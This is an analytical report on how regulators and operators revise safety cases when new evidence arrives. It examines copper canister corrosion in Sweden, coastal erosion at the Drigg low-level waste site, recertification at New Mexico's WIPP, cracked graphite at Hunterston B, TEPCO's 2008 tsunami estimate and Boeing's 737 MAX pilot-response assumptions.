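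### Retrieved test packages

Field tests expose copper to real clay and groundwater. SKB's LOT experiment at its Äspö underground laboratory heats copper tubes packed in bentonite. MKG reports that a package SKB retrieved in 2006, after five years, showed "unexpectedly high corrosion". In 2018, MKG complained that SKB had refused to retrieve the next one. MKG also cites pits in copper from FEBEX, an 18-year heater test at Grimsel in Switzerland.

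Hedin and colleagues report average corrosion depths of 0.2 to 10 micrometres in large field tests. They attribute the corrosion to oxygen trapped at the start and, in some cases, to sulphide. MKG replies that the copper and clay use up the trapped oxygen within weeks or months, so it cannot explain corrosion in tests lasting many years.

If the copper kept corroding at 10 micrometres every 18 years, the wall would be gone in about 90,000 years, but if trapped air caused the damage, it would stop when the oxygen ran out.

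MKG's point about timing does not settle whether trapped air caused the corrosion, because oxygen can do all its damage in the first few months. The extent of the damage depends on how much oxygen is present. The clay around one canister would initially hold about 1.7 cubic metres of air. If all the oxygen in that air corroded the copper evenly, it would remove roughly 25 micrometres, a negligible part of the canister wall. A similar calculation for each test package would show whether trapped air could explain the average depth of corrosion, but not whether it could explain a few deep pits. Comparing similar packages retrieved after different periods would also help, because damage from trapped air should level off, while a continuing reaction would keep removing copper.

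The packages are much less useful for testing the claim about pure water. At SKB's bounding rate of 1 nanometre a year, copper would lose 0.018 micrometres in 18 years, far too little to notice beside the other corrosion. Even the critics' 10 to 100 nanometres a year would remove only 0.18 to 1.8 micrometres, which oxygen could also have removed.

### What if every canister failed?

In September 2019, SSM found that SKB had answered the court's questions satisfactorily and kept its recommendation (*Remiss av Svensk Kärnbränslehantering AB:s kompletterande yttrande i ärende om tillåtlighetsprövning*, 2019). SSM said that whether copper reacts with pure water at all had not been decisive, because any such reaction was too small to matter and the repository would contain sulphide in any case. It wanted no more experiments on that question, but agreed that SKB should do further work on hydrogen,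 cracking and slow deformation before applying to start operation.

SSM also argued that the canister should not be assessed alone, since the clay and rock both protect the copper and slow any release. SKB had calculated that even if every canister failed very early, the risk would be about equal to the regulatory limit. If this is right, the dispute over copper matters much less than one would expect from the effort both sides put into it.

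However, SKB had used a less pessimistic model of how radioactive substances move through soil, water and food than in its 2011 assessment. SSM said that the change might be justified but declined to comment on the resulting doses without a fuller account of the assumptions. SSM's consultants had used the older model and assumed that all the canisters failed over 100, 300 or 1,000 years. They calculated peak doses of 0.3 to 1 millisievert a year, about 20 to 70 times the dose that corresponds to the limit. Their scenarios also differed from SKB's, so the choice of model may not explain the whole difference in doses.

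SSM accurately described these doses as comparable to natural background radiation, which is reassuring about the scale of a disaster. But the comparison does not show that the repository would meet the Swedish limit without working canisters. On the consultants' figures, it would do so only if most of the canisters lasted.

The clay might no longer be working either. Szakálos and Leygraf thought the water driving the sauna effect would crack it first. Their prediction may well be wrong, but a calculation that removes only the canisters cannot show that.

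### Approval and the position in late 2026

Long-term responsibility was easier to settle. Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista* (2020), the papers for a council meeting in the host municipality, notes that parliament had clarified the state's responsibility in June 2020 and that the municipality now considered the matter resolved. The municipality relied on SSM's expertise on long-term safety, so its position was not a separate check on the copper evidence.

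When the government approved the repository in January 2022, it had SKB's new evidence and SSM's review of it, neither of which the court had in 2018. However, SSM had already recommended approval before SKB produced that evidence, so its review was not a fresh judgment of the case.

In March 2023, SKB (2023) announced an updated analysis that included about ten years of further research. Allan Hedin, the SKB safety analyst who had led the 2019 reply, said that the main conclusion was the same and now had more scientific support. The analysis forms part of the safety report that SSM has to approve before SKB can start building the repository. In October 2024, the same Land and Environment Court (Mark- och miljödomstolen, 2024) granted environmental permits to build and operate the repository. SKB signed a contract in June 2025 for the access tunnels and the first parts of the repository.

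In late 2026, no spent fuel lies in the repository, so SKB can still change the canister or the design without retrieving anything. Under the stepwise procedure, SKB will need SSM's approval again before burying the first canister. That step will test SSM's decision to leave some of the questions about cracking for later.

### Did Finland have the same dispute?

Finland chose the same type of repository and gave its waste company, Posiva, a construction licence in 2015. Researchers there also studied whether copper corrodes without oxygen. A 2003 Posiva report was among the early ones to suggest that it might, while Ollila's later flask experiments suggested that it does not. The dispute delayed Sweden's approval but not Finland's construction licence.

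The most likely reason is procedural. In Sweden, an environmental court heard the critics in person and judged the evidence separately from the nuclear regulator, while Finland had no such stage. The Finnish decision is therefore weak evidence that the Swedish court was too cautious.

It also does not independently confirm SKB's chemistry. SKB and Posiva developed the canister welding method together, and Posiva staff reviewed SKB's 2019 answers before publication. If SKB has misunderstood how copper behaves underground, Posiva has probably made the same mistake.

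## How do regulators make operators reopen a safety case?

Unlike the Forsmark repository, which is still empty, Britain's Low Level Waste Repository, near Drigg on the Cumbrian coast, has taken radioactive waste since 1959, so any revised estimate there applies partly to waste already in the ground. The regulator, the Environment Agency, can stop the operator from adding more waste until the operator produces a better safety case.

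The older waste lies in trenches and the newer waste in concrete vaults, the nearest about 350 metres from the sea. The coast is receding, and erosion will almost certainly destroy the site. The key parameter is when the sea will arrive. Once the Agency's control of the site ends, the British risk guidance level of one in a million a year applies. The operator converts this to a dose of 20 microsieverts a year for people certain to be exposed.

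### The 2002 safety cases and the limit on disposal

British Nuclear Fuels, which then ran the site, submitted two safety cases in September 2002, one for the operating period and one for the time after closure. *The 2011 Environmental Safety Case* (2011), by a later operator, LLW Repository Ltd, quotes the Agency's reasons for finding them inadequate. Calculated doses and risks from waste already in the ground were significantly above the regulatory targets, and the sea could destroy the repository in 500 to 5,000 years. People working on the shore during the erosion were among those with excessive calculated doses. The operator had also given too little thought to ways of reducing the harm.

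In May 2006 the Agency let the site stay open but allowed disposal only until Vault 8, the vault then in use, was full. After that, the operator could accept more waste only for storage. The authorisation also set deadlines for a list of tasks, including a new safety case by 1 May 2011. The operator therefore had a strong reason to produce a convincing case, because without one disposal would end when Vault 8 was full.

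After reviewing an interim submission made in 2008, the Agency accepted that the sea would probably destroy the repository within several thousand years. It told the operator to treat erosion as the expected course of events and to calculate the resulting doses more carefully. It also said it would accept the risk of eventual disruption by the sea if the operator met the dose and risk requirements and had reduced the risks as far as was reasonable. An early estimated date for the erosion, which had previously counted against the site in itself, now mattered only because of its effect on the dose.

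### When will the sea arrive?

The 2002 figure of 500 to 5,000 years refers to the destruction of the repository, while the main estimates in the later safety cases are for the start of erosion. *Site Evolution* (2026), by the present operator, Nuclear Waste Services, gives separate estimates for three greenhouse gas emissions paths. In the reference scenario, emissions stay near their current level until mid-century and then fall.

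| Safety case | Erosion begins (years from now) | Start date in the dose calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 400–900 | 1,000, with variants of 300 and 3,000 |
| 2026, high emissions | 500–1,000 | 750 |
| 2026, reference | 1,000–1,500 | 1,250 |
| 2026, low emissions | 1,500–2,000 | 1,750 |

The main dose calculation in 2011 used a start date slightly later than any in the range that Nuclear Waste Services now attributes to that safety case. The 300-year variant covered the earlier dates.

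The 2026 ranges come from expert judgement, informed by several methods that give widely different results. In one model, a cliff that retreats faster supplies more gravel to the beach, and the larger beach then protects the cliff. Under this model's reference scenario, the sea reaches the vaults in 1,800 years. Nuclear Waste Services considers this too late, because the model's errors build up over such a long run. A second model, which simulates waves wearing away the shore, gives 500 years. That is probably too early, since the modellers calibrated it to a fairly high historical rate of erosion and assumed that the amount of material on the beach never changes.

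Old maps and photographs show the cliffs retreating by 0.1 to 0.25 metres a year since the 1840s. At those rates, the cliffs would take 1,400 to 3,500 years to retreat the 350 metres, but this estimate is useful only if the sea rises about as slowly as it has in the past. A simple geometric rule gave less than 100 years. Nuclear Waste Services rejected that result because it implied erosion of 4 metres a year, far above anything in the historical record.

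Choosing a range between two models with opposite biases is reasonable, but the experts' final ranges are narrower than the gap between the models. With high emissions, the wave model gives 350 years, earlier than the lower end of the experts' range. Experts often make their ranges too narrow, so the spread between the models is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

Nuclear Waste Services attributes the later estimates mainly to lower projections of sea-level rise. The 2011 safety case allowed for a rise of 1.1 to 21.1 metres at the site over 1,000 years. The new projections for the same period are 1.3, 4.7 and 14.2 metres for low, reference and high emissions. The new reference projection is close to the low one from 2011.

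The change is therefore smaller than a comparison of the 2011 range with the 2026 reference range suggests. With high emissions, erosion begins after 500 to 1,000 years, only 100 years later than the 2011 estimate of 400 to 900 years. Nuclear Waste Services gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so nobody can calculate from its figures how much the expected date has moved.

### How much does the date affect the dose?

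Nuclear Waste Services' *Assessment of Long-Term Radiological Impacts* (2026) calculates doses to three groups: people who walk on the beach in front of the eroding site, people who fish along the nearby coast, and people who eat a lot of local seafood. The 2011 safety case used similar groups. The table gives the peak doses in microsieverts a year.

| Group | 2011, main calculation | 2026, high emissions | 2026, reference | 2026, low emissions |
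|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach walkers | 19 | 13 | 22 | 11 |
| Inshore fishermen | 11 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Seafood eaters | 12 | 23 | 15 | 12 |

The figures for the two years are not directly comparable, because the 2026 calculation includes some more radioactive waste that the site may accept in future. The two calculations also used different assumptions about habits and transport.

The 2011 variants isolate the effect of timing better. When erosion began after 300 years instead of 1,000, the dose to seafood eaters rose from 12 to 47 microsieverts. When it began after 3,000 years, the dose fell to 3. Over that range, the dose is roughly proportional to the time before erosion begins, raised to the power −1.2. The calculation assumed that an earlier start also meant faster erosion, so the same waste entered the sea over a shorter period.

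Beach walkers were much less affected. Faster erosion moves waste across the beach more quickly, but the concentration there stays about the same, apart from radioactive decay. Most of the short-lived radioactivity will have decayed within 300 years. The peak dose to walkers comes mainly from the decay products of thorium-232. Its half-life is about 14 billion years, so a delay of a thousand years makes no difference to how much remains.

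LLW Repository Ltd did not have probabilities for the different dates, so it could not calculate a mean risk. It argued that the variants were also consistent with the guidance level because the mean would be below the highest result from the individual variants. This does not follow, because the highest result was 47 microsieverts and a mean below 47 can still be above 20. A better defence is that the operator considered erosion within 300 years very unlikely.

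In the 2026 reference calculation, the dose to beach walkers is 22 microsieverts, slightly above the guidance level. Nuclear Waste Services describes the results as consistent with the guidance. The level is not a strict limit, and the excess is much smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation. But the result leaves no margin for an unfavourable revision, whereas the Swedish calculations left a margin of at least a factor of 14. The peak dose comes from waste in the old trenches, so stricter rules for new waste would not reduce it.

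Other inputs can change this dose more than the date does. If the radioactive substances attach to coarser grains and leave the beach five times more slowly, the dose to walkers doubles to 44 microsieverts. Nuclear Waste Services considers that unlikely because the important substances in the trenches probably move at least as fast as the rest of the material. With high emissions, the sea would be high enough that the trenches would lie below beach level when it reached them, and the peak dose from their waste would be about a quarter of the reference value.

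### What the full reviews covered besides erosion

The most serious result in the 2011 safety case concerned gas. Rotting material in the vaults could release methane containing radioactive carbon-14, which plants on top of the closed repository would take up. The operator calculated that a smallholder living on food grown there 100 years after closure would receive a dose of 680 microsieverts a year, 34 times the level it used for comparison. It told the Agency that better modelling, stronger packaging and more careful placement of the waste should reduce the calculated dose.

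In 2026, the calculated risk from carbon-14 and radon together was 8 in 100 million a year, about 500 times lower than the 2011 risk from carbon-14 alone. Nuclear Waste Services is now much more confident that the final cap will keep water out, which would slow corrosion and the microbes that produce gas. Even if the cap's plastic membrane degrades, the calculated risk is only about 1.3 in 10 million. Still, a change this large in the operator's favour deserves at least as much scrutiny as the erosion date.

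Monitoring also showed that the temporary cap over the trenches was performing worse than expected. The operator investigated, found damage to the membrane, and is now replacing the cap. Waiting for the next full safety case would have let rainwater into the trenches for longer.

An operator can also use a review to consider changes that would use up some of its safety margin. Government policy since May 2024 has encouraged the disposal of some less hazardous intermediate-level waste at Drigg, and the 2026 safety case examines that option. With low-level waste alone, the vaults would give beach walkers a peak dose of 2.1 microsieverts a year. Adding the intermediate-level waste would raise this to 11, so most of the dose from the vaults would come from the added waste. The higher dose is still within the guidance level, and nobody has yet decided to dispose of such waste there.

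### From 2011 to 2026

The Agency took more than four years to review the 2011 safety case and decide on a new permit. It sent the operator, LLWR, five formal technical queries about coastal erosion, then concluded that the projections were reasonable and represented the best knowledge available. LLWR applied for the permit in October 2013. The new permit took effect on 1 November 2015, allowing disposal to continue and requiring another safety case by 3 May 2021.

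That date later became 1 May 2026. The operator and the Agency agreed the timing, according to Nuclear Waste Services' *Addressing Regulatory Requirements and Feedback* (2026). It is less clear why they chose five more years. In 2011 the operator had suggested updating the safety case before it built the next vault, which it then expected to do in about ten years. That vault, Vault 10, is still at the planning stage, so slower building may partly explain the extension.

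According to Nuclear Waste Services' *2026 Environmental Safety Case for the LLWR* (2026), the permit required the operator to review the whole life of the facility, meet the latest regulatory guidance and deal with the findings from the Agency's previous review. Those findings included 29 "forward issues", areas in which the Agency wanted further improvement. The operator must therefore use each review, held every decade or so, to answer the objections to its last safety case.

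The two sides also discussed the new safety case while the operator was writing it. After the Agency commented on the climate scenarios, for example, the operator adopted high emissions as its central assumption for the period when the site is still under a permit. Early comments can prevent years of work on an unacceptable method. But the Agency must then judge methods that it helped to choose, which may make it slower to notice their weaknesses.

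The Agency now has to review the safety case, which the operator issued in May 2026. If the review takes as long as the last one, the decision will come around the end of 2030, almost twenty years after the operator submitted the previous case.

### A five-year rule in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad in New Mexico, has a stricter timetable. Since 1999, the US Department of Energy has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from the nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed there, about 655 metres below the surface. A 1992 Act of Congress requires the Department to show every five years that the repository still meets the disposal standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then decides whether to recertify it. Because the interval is set by statute, the two agencies cannot agree to a later date between themselves, as the British operator and regulator did.

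The Department applied in 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2019, and the EPA recertified the repository in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. The Act gives the EPA six months to decide, but the agency starts counting when it declares the application complete. The rule therefore sets a firmer deadline for the application than for the decision.

The drilling rate is one input that has changed substantially. Salt slowly closes around the waste and lets very little water through, so most of the calculated releases come from future oil and gas drilling that hits the repository. Nobody can predict drilling over 10,000 years, so the EPA's rules require the Department to count the deep wells drilled in the surrounding Delaware Basin during the past century and assume that the average rate continues.

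The Department's original application in 1996 used a drilling rate of 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The rate was about 67 in the 2014 application and 99 in the 2019 one, a larger proportional rise in five years than in the previous eighteen. It rose because the region had a drilling boom and because early years with few wells dropped out of the average as the hundred-year window moved forward.

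More than doubling the drilling rate more than doubles the average number of boreholes that hit waste. The effect on compliance is somewhat smaller, because the EPA limits the probability of a large total release. The chance of exceeding the permitted amount over 10,000 years must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that amount must be below 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that an average of five boreholes hit waste at random times and that each releases the same amount. The chance of more than 8 hits is then less than 1 in 10, and the chance of more than 13 is less than 1 in 1,000. If the average doubles to ten, the corresponding numbers of hits become 14 and 21, so the releases at the two probabilities that matter rise by factors of about 1.75 and 1.6. In the real applications, the Department also changed other inputs, including the waste inventory and the solubility of plutonium,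 so the difference between two totals does not show the effect of drilling alone. The EPA found the totals within the limits each time.

The New Mexico rule fixes the method for calculating the drilling rate rather than the rate itself, so operators cannot keep a convenient old number when new records change it. For Yucca Mountain, by contrast, the regulator fixed the percolation range. The New Mexico rule still assumes that drillers over the next 10,000 years will behave like those of the past century, and recertification does not test that assumption.

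### What happens between scheduled reviews?

A fixed date forces the operator to re-examine old assumptions even when nobody suspects that they are wrong. However, evidence that appears just after a submission may not be fully assessed for years. The new safety case also changes many inputs at once, as the Drigg figures for gas and erosion show, so reviewers may not be able to tell how much of an improvement comes from measurements and how much from new modelling choices. They could ask the operator to rerun the old calculation, changing one input at a time.

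A second kind of duty is triggered by new information rather than a set date. Nuclear Waste Services' procedures provide for an earlier major review if significant information arises. In New Mexico, the Department must report significant changes to the EPA, which can modify, suspend or revoke the certification without waiting for the next five-year application.

Such duties work only if somebody finds the information, recognises that it matters and passes it on. The operator may prefer to call a result insignificant, and an employee may keep quiet about an error, as one did at Yucca Mountain. The duties also don't cover measurements that nobody has made. The operator's existing monitoring revealed the damaged cap at Drigg.

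Most changes are too small for either kind of review, so operators screen them. The 2011 Drigg safety case describes a formal process in which staff examine each change to the waste, the design or the understanding of the site and decide whether the assessment models need updating. The operator had to use this approach almost immediately. Its calculations relied on the 2007 edition of the national waste inventory, and the 2010 edition came out only weeks before the submission. The operator submitted the safety case without updating it and promised to review the differences afterwards.

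Radioactive Waste Management had a similar problem with its planned deep repository, because its 2016 safety case used the 2013 waste inventory and a 2016 edition followed soon afterwards. The organisation compared the two inventories to see whether the differences mattered, which was much quicker than writing a new safety case. This is sensible for an inventory that changes every few years, provided the comparison covers the radionuclides that contribute most to the dose and not just the total volume.

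Screening can miss the combined effect of many small changes. If ten successive changes each raise the calculated dose by 5 per cent, none looks important, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. If the screening test uses the existing model, it also cannot detect a process that the model leaves out. For example, a larger volume of metal waste might look harmless in a model that does not include the gas produced when the metal corrodes.

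A running total helps with the first of these problems. At Drigg, the operator planned to check each year how much of the site's permitted capacity for radioactive substances the accepted waste had used. Changes to the models are harder to add up, because one may alter the effect of another. The operator would have to rerun the whole calculation periodically with all the accepted changes included, even if no single change had been large enough to require it.

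## What happens when inspections or accidents revise a parameter in a system already in use?

New evidence about a working system often arrives between scheduled reviews, and someone then has to decide whether the system may keep running while specialists study it. At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, an inspection showed that the operator had underestimated how fast a reactor core was cracking, and the reactor stayed shut for almost two and a half years. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, but had not acted on this when such a wave came in 2011. Boeing made a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault in its 737 MAX, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after two crashes.

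### Why cracks in graphite matter

Hunterston B had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a type found only in Britain. *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes each core as about 3,000 graphite bricks that lock together with keys and slots. The graphite slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Some vertical channels through the core hold uranium fuel, and others hold control rods, which absorb neutrons to shut the reactor down. Decades of radiation shrink the fuel-channel bricks, and the resulting stress can crack them from top to bottom.

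A brick with one crack up to 6 millimetres wide behaves much like an intact one. Wider cracks, or several cracks in one brick, give the bricks room to shift. If enough of them shift, a channel may bend so far that a control rod jams, especially during an earthquake. Cracking can also impair cooling, because loose fragments may block the gas flow and a bent channel may open gaps that let gas bypass part of the fuel.

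The operator, EDF, had to show that all 81 control rods would still enter the reactor core after a one-in-10,000-year earthquake. Twelve of the rods are more flexible and can shut the reactor down by themselves, and a nitrogen system can then keep it shut down. EDF treated both as extra protection, outside its main argument.

In early 2018, EDF's safety case allowed it to operate with up to 350 cracked bricks and included analysis showing that the core would still work with up to 700.

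### What the 2018 inspection found

Before EDF inspected Reactor 3 in March 2018, it told ONR how it would respond to different results. According to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), EDF would need a new safety case before restarting if the sample had more than 13 newly cracked bricks. The inspection found 25 newly cracked bricks.

Fourteen of these had cracked in the way EDF expected. The other 11 cracked because a crack in a neighbouring brick had opened and put stress on them, which EDF's forecasts had not allowed for. The error was partly in the model, not just in an input value. But the 14 expected cracks alone would have exceeded the trigger, and EDF also had to revise its estimate of how often such cracks formed.

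The inspection covered only a small part of the core, so EDF used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The estimate for Reactor 3 was 505 cracked bricks at 99.9 per cent confidence, 44 per cent above the operating allowance but below 700. *Safety fears as Hunterston's cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble*, published by the Scottish investigative outlet The Ferret, gives a lower estimate of 377, probably because it is a central estimate rather than a cautious upper one.

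Later that year EDF examined 38 more channels, chosen because they were near known cracks, and found another 70 cracked bricks. Some bricks looked as if they might eventually split into three or more pieces. EDF had considered this possibility eight years earlier, but its safety case did not explicitly justify running the reactor with such bricks.

### How the limit rose to 1,900

EDF's next safety cases allowed for much more damage. The table compares the number of cracked bricks with the number EDF's analysis showed to be tolerable. The first row gives the estimate after the inspection, and the other rows give forecasts for the end of the proposed operating period, all at 99.9 per cent confidence.

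| Date and reactor | Cracked bricks | Tolerable number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Reactor 3 | 505 | 700 | 1.4 |
| August 2019, Reactor 4 | Fewer than 505 | 1,331 | More than 2.6 |
| August 2020, Reactor 3 | 781 | 1,331 | 1.7 |
| April 2021, Reactor 3 | 947 | 1,900 | 2.0 |

The last forecast for Reactor 3 put the number of cracks at nearly twice the first estimate, but the margin was larger because EDF had raised the limit by even more. Rita Holmes, a local critic, told The Ferret that a lot was at stake if the experts were wrong again.

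EDF Energy replied that 350 was a prudent assumption for that stage of the reactor's life and had never been the limit of safe operation. ONR's documents support this. EDF had always planned to justify higher numbers as the core aged, and it had already analysed 700. But the original allowance was also supposed to cover the cracking until the next inspection, and the cracking had exceeded it.

The figure of 1,331 came from assuming cracks in every fuel brick in five middle layers of the central core, and in a fifth of those in another layer. To show that the rods would still go in, EDF used a computer model of the whole core and tests on full-size channels. The model predicted that a control-rod channel would bend by up to 10 millimetres in normal operation, about twice the worst distortion measured at Hunterston. In the tests, rods tolerated 20 to 30 millimetres in channels of similar shape,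 and about 15 in the most complicated shape. The evidence for normal operation is strong because it comes from physical tests as well as the computer model.

The earthquake analysis was less straightforward. ONR had asked for a more realistic method, in which overloaded keys break during the simulated earthquake. In some of the first runs with this method, the channels bent more than the clearance allowed. EDF attributed one group of these results to an artificial symmetry in the model, and those results disappeared when EDF added natural variation in the graphite. ONR noted that EDF did not make this variation a permanent part of its method. EDF also revised its model of the building to remove constraints that it thought exaggerated the shaking.

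Several later corrections went against EDF. By 2020 it had found that its core model did not adequately capture the building's rocking and that some keys could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. When it included these changes and a more severe assumption about the building, many more keys broke in the simulation. EDF therefore added up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks to the 49 it already predicted. The total of about 150 was still half of the 300 it had shown to be tolerable. The conclusion survived these corrections, which supports it more strongly than the earlier, more favourable changes did.

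Even so, ONR's graphite inspector wrote in August 2020 that the method was "approaching its limit of viability". In April 2021, ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* accepted a limit of 1,900. By then EDF had revised the estimate of ground motion, added friction to the earthquake model and represented badly cracked bricks more realistically. No inspection had yet found a brick with three or more full-height cracks.

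### Permission for a few months at a time

ONR accepted the higher limits but allowed the reactors to run only for short periods. In August 2019 it let Reactor 4 restart for about four months. Reactor 4 was about nine months younger than Reactor 3, so four months of operation should not take its cracking beyond what inspectors had already seen in Reactor 3. ONR gave weight to this comparison because some of EDF's earlier predictions had proved "not wholly accurate" once data arrived. ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) adds that the reactor's longer-term condition remained uncertain.

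In August 2020 ONR allowed Reactor 3 to restart for about six months. It gave Reactor 4 a similar period the following month (ONR, 2020). In April 2021 it permitted a final six months for each reactor, subject to satisfactory inspections. These short periods limited how long an error in the cracking forecast could go unnoticed. ONR also asked independent statisticians to check the predictions. Inspections after the 2019 restarts at Hunterston and its sister station, Hinkley Point B, found cracking within the range EDF had forecast.

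Hunterston B closed in January 2022. ONR confirmed that all the fuel had gone, and the site passed to the state-owned decommissioning company under a new licence in April 2026.

### The reactors still running in 2026

Four stations with gas-cooled reactors were still operating in 2026. EDF expects to close Hartlepool and Heysham 1 in March 2028, though the American Nuclear Society's *EDF fleet update has encouraging news for U.K. nuclear industry* reports that the company hopes to run them until at least 2030. EDF plans to close Torness and Heysham 2 in March 2030.

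Forecasting is still a problem at Torness, east of Edinburgh. The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*, based on documents and figures released by ONR, reports that the estimated number of cracked bricks in one reactor rose from 585 in March 2025 to 782 that August. EDF found the first crack in the other reactor in May 2025, and the estimate there was 62 by February 2026. ONR's expert panel saw a "trend of under-predicting cracking", and ONR formally required EDF to address its ability to predict the number of cracks.

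EDF also wanted to relax the limit on tolerable damage, but the two sides had not agreed after a series of meetings in 2025. Campaigners fear that EDF and the government will press ONR to accept smaller margins. ONR says the current number of cracks does not challenge the margins in the safety case, and EDF calls the regulator's questions a healthy part of the system. ONR redacted much of the technical material, so outsiders cannot judge how large those margins are.

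### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes how the company later revised this figure. In 2002 a standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers gave 5.7 metres, and an update in 2009 gave 6.1. TEPCO made modest improvements in response.

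The four reactors that the tsunami later hit hardest stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and much of the emergency power equipment was in basements. A wave below 10 metres could damage the seawater pumps on the shore, but a higher one could flood the buildings and disable most of the backup power at once.

In 2002 a government research body had proposed that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. In 2008 TEPCO's staff tested this assumption by recalculating the tsunami height with the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami moved south to that stretch. The calculated water level reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, nearly three times TEPCO's 2002 figure.

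On 11 March 2011, the largest tsunami wave to hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant reached 14 to 15 metres, according to the IAEA. The flooding cut off almost all power for cooling, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

The Japanese government's investigation committee found that TEPCO's managers had regarded the 2008 result of 15.7 metres as hypothetical. After learning that a seawall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build, the managers decided in July 2008 to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the method. TEPCO's own investigation also called the figure a trial calculation without an established basis. The company did not tell the regulator about it until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

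In 2006 the regulator ordered operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but this review did not bring the figure out sooner. TEPCO had not submitted its final tsunami assessment when the wave struck. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

TEPCO had some reason to doubt the estimate, because experts disagreed about the earthquake source and the standard method gave a much lower figure. The close match with the 2011 wave was also partly luck, since the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation and broke a different area of the fault. These doubts justified further study, but they did not justify leaving the plant as it was in the meantime. TEPCO could have sealed doors and openings or put spare power supplies on higher ground long before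 it could have finished a seawall.

Whether such measures would have prevented the accident is still disputed. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, reasoning that a seawall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual wave, which came over a much wider front. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight buildings.

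### The pilot assumption behind the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has software called MCAS, which pushes the plane's nose down if a sensor shows that it is pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS does this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The original version used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

Engineers rate a possible failure by its worst effect on the aircraft, which depends partly on what the pilots do. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement, pull back on the control column and promptly use the trim switches to reverse the movement. Boeing also assumed that, if necessary,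 they would follow a memorised procedure to cut off power to the stabiliser motor.

If pilots respond in this way, the fault mainly adds to their workload. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. Under American certification guidance, a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. If the assumption about pilots was wrong, the permitted failure rate could be ten thousand times too high, and relying on one sensor would be unacceptable.

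A delay of a few seconds could change the result. The U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reports that the guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that the Boeing employees who knew of this and were authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told the agency.

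Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 in just over nine. Boeing tested pilots' responses to this movement in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, the tests did not reproduce the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time, including a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude.

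### Two crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out the shaking of the control column and the procedure they had used, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. It crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board.

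Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. The first was that the assumptions about pilots' responses had proved incorrect, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. The committee also cited MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals, a miscalibrated replacement sensor, and failings in maintenance and crew performance. The assumptions about pilots were therefore one of several causes, but they had allowed Boeing to leave the aircraft exposed to the other failures.

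On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and to use the existing procedure. A month later, it estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. Most of these would have happened many years later, when far more of the aircraft were flying, so the estimated risk while Boeing prepared a correction was small, and the FAA let flights continue.

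On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had cut off the motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that it had played a part but objected that the final report did not adequately cover the crew's handling of speed and thrust.

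China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA grounded it two days later, lifting the ban in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

### How long did each response take?

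| | Hunterston B | Fukushima Daiichi | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direct evidence | Inspection, March 2018 | Calculation, 2008 | Simulator test, 2012 |
| Who had it | Operator and regulator | Operator; regulator from March 2011 | Manufacturer; regulators only after the first crash |
| Time until operation stopped | None for Reactor 3; about 7 months for Reactor 4 | About 3 years, when the tsunami struck | More than 6 years from the test; 135 days from the first crash |
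| Operation meanwhile | Reactor 4 only | Yes | Yes, from entry into service in 2017 |

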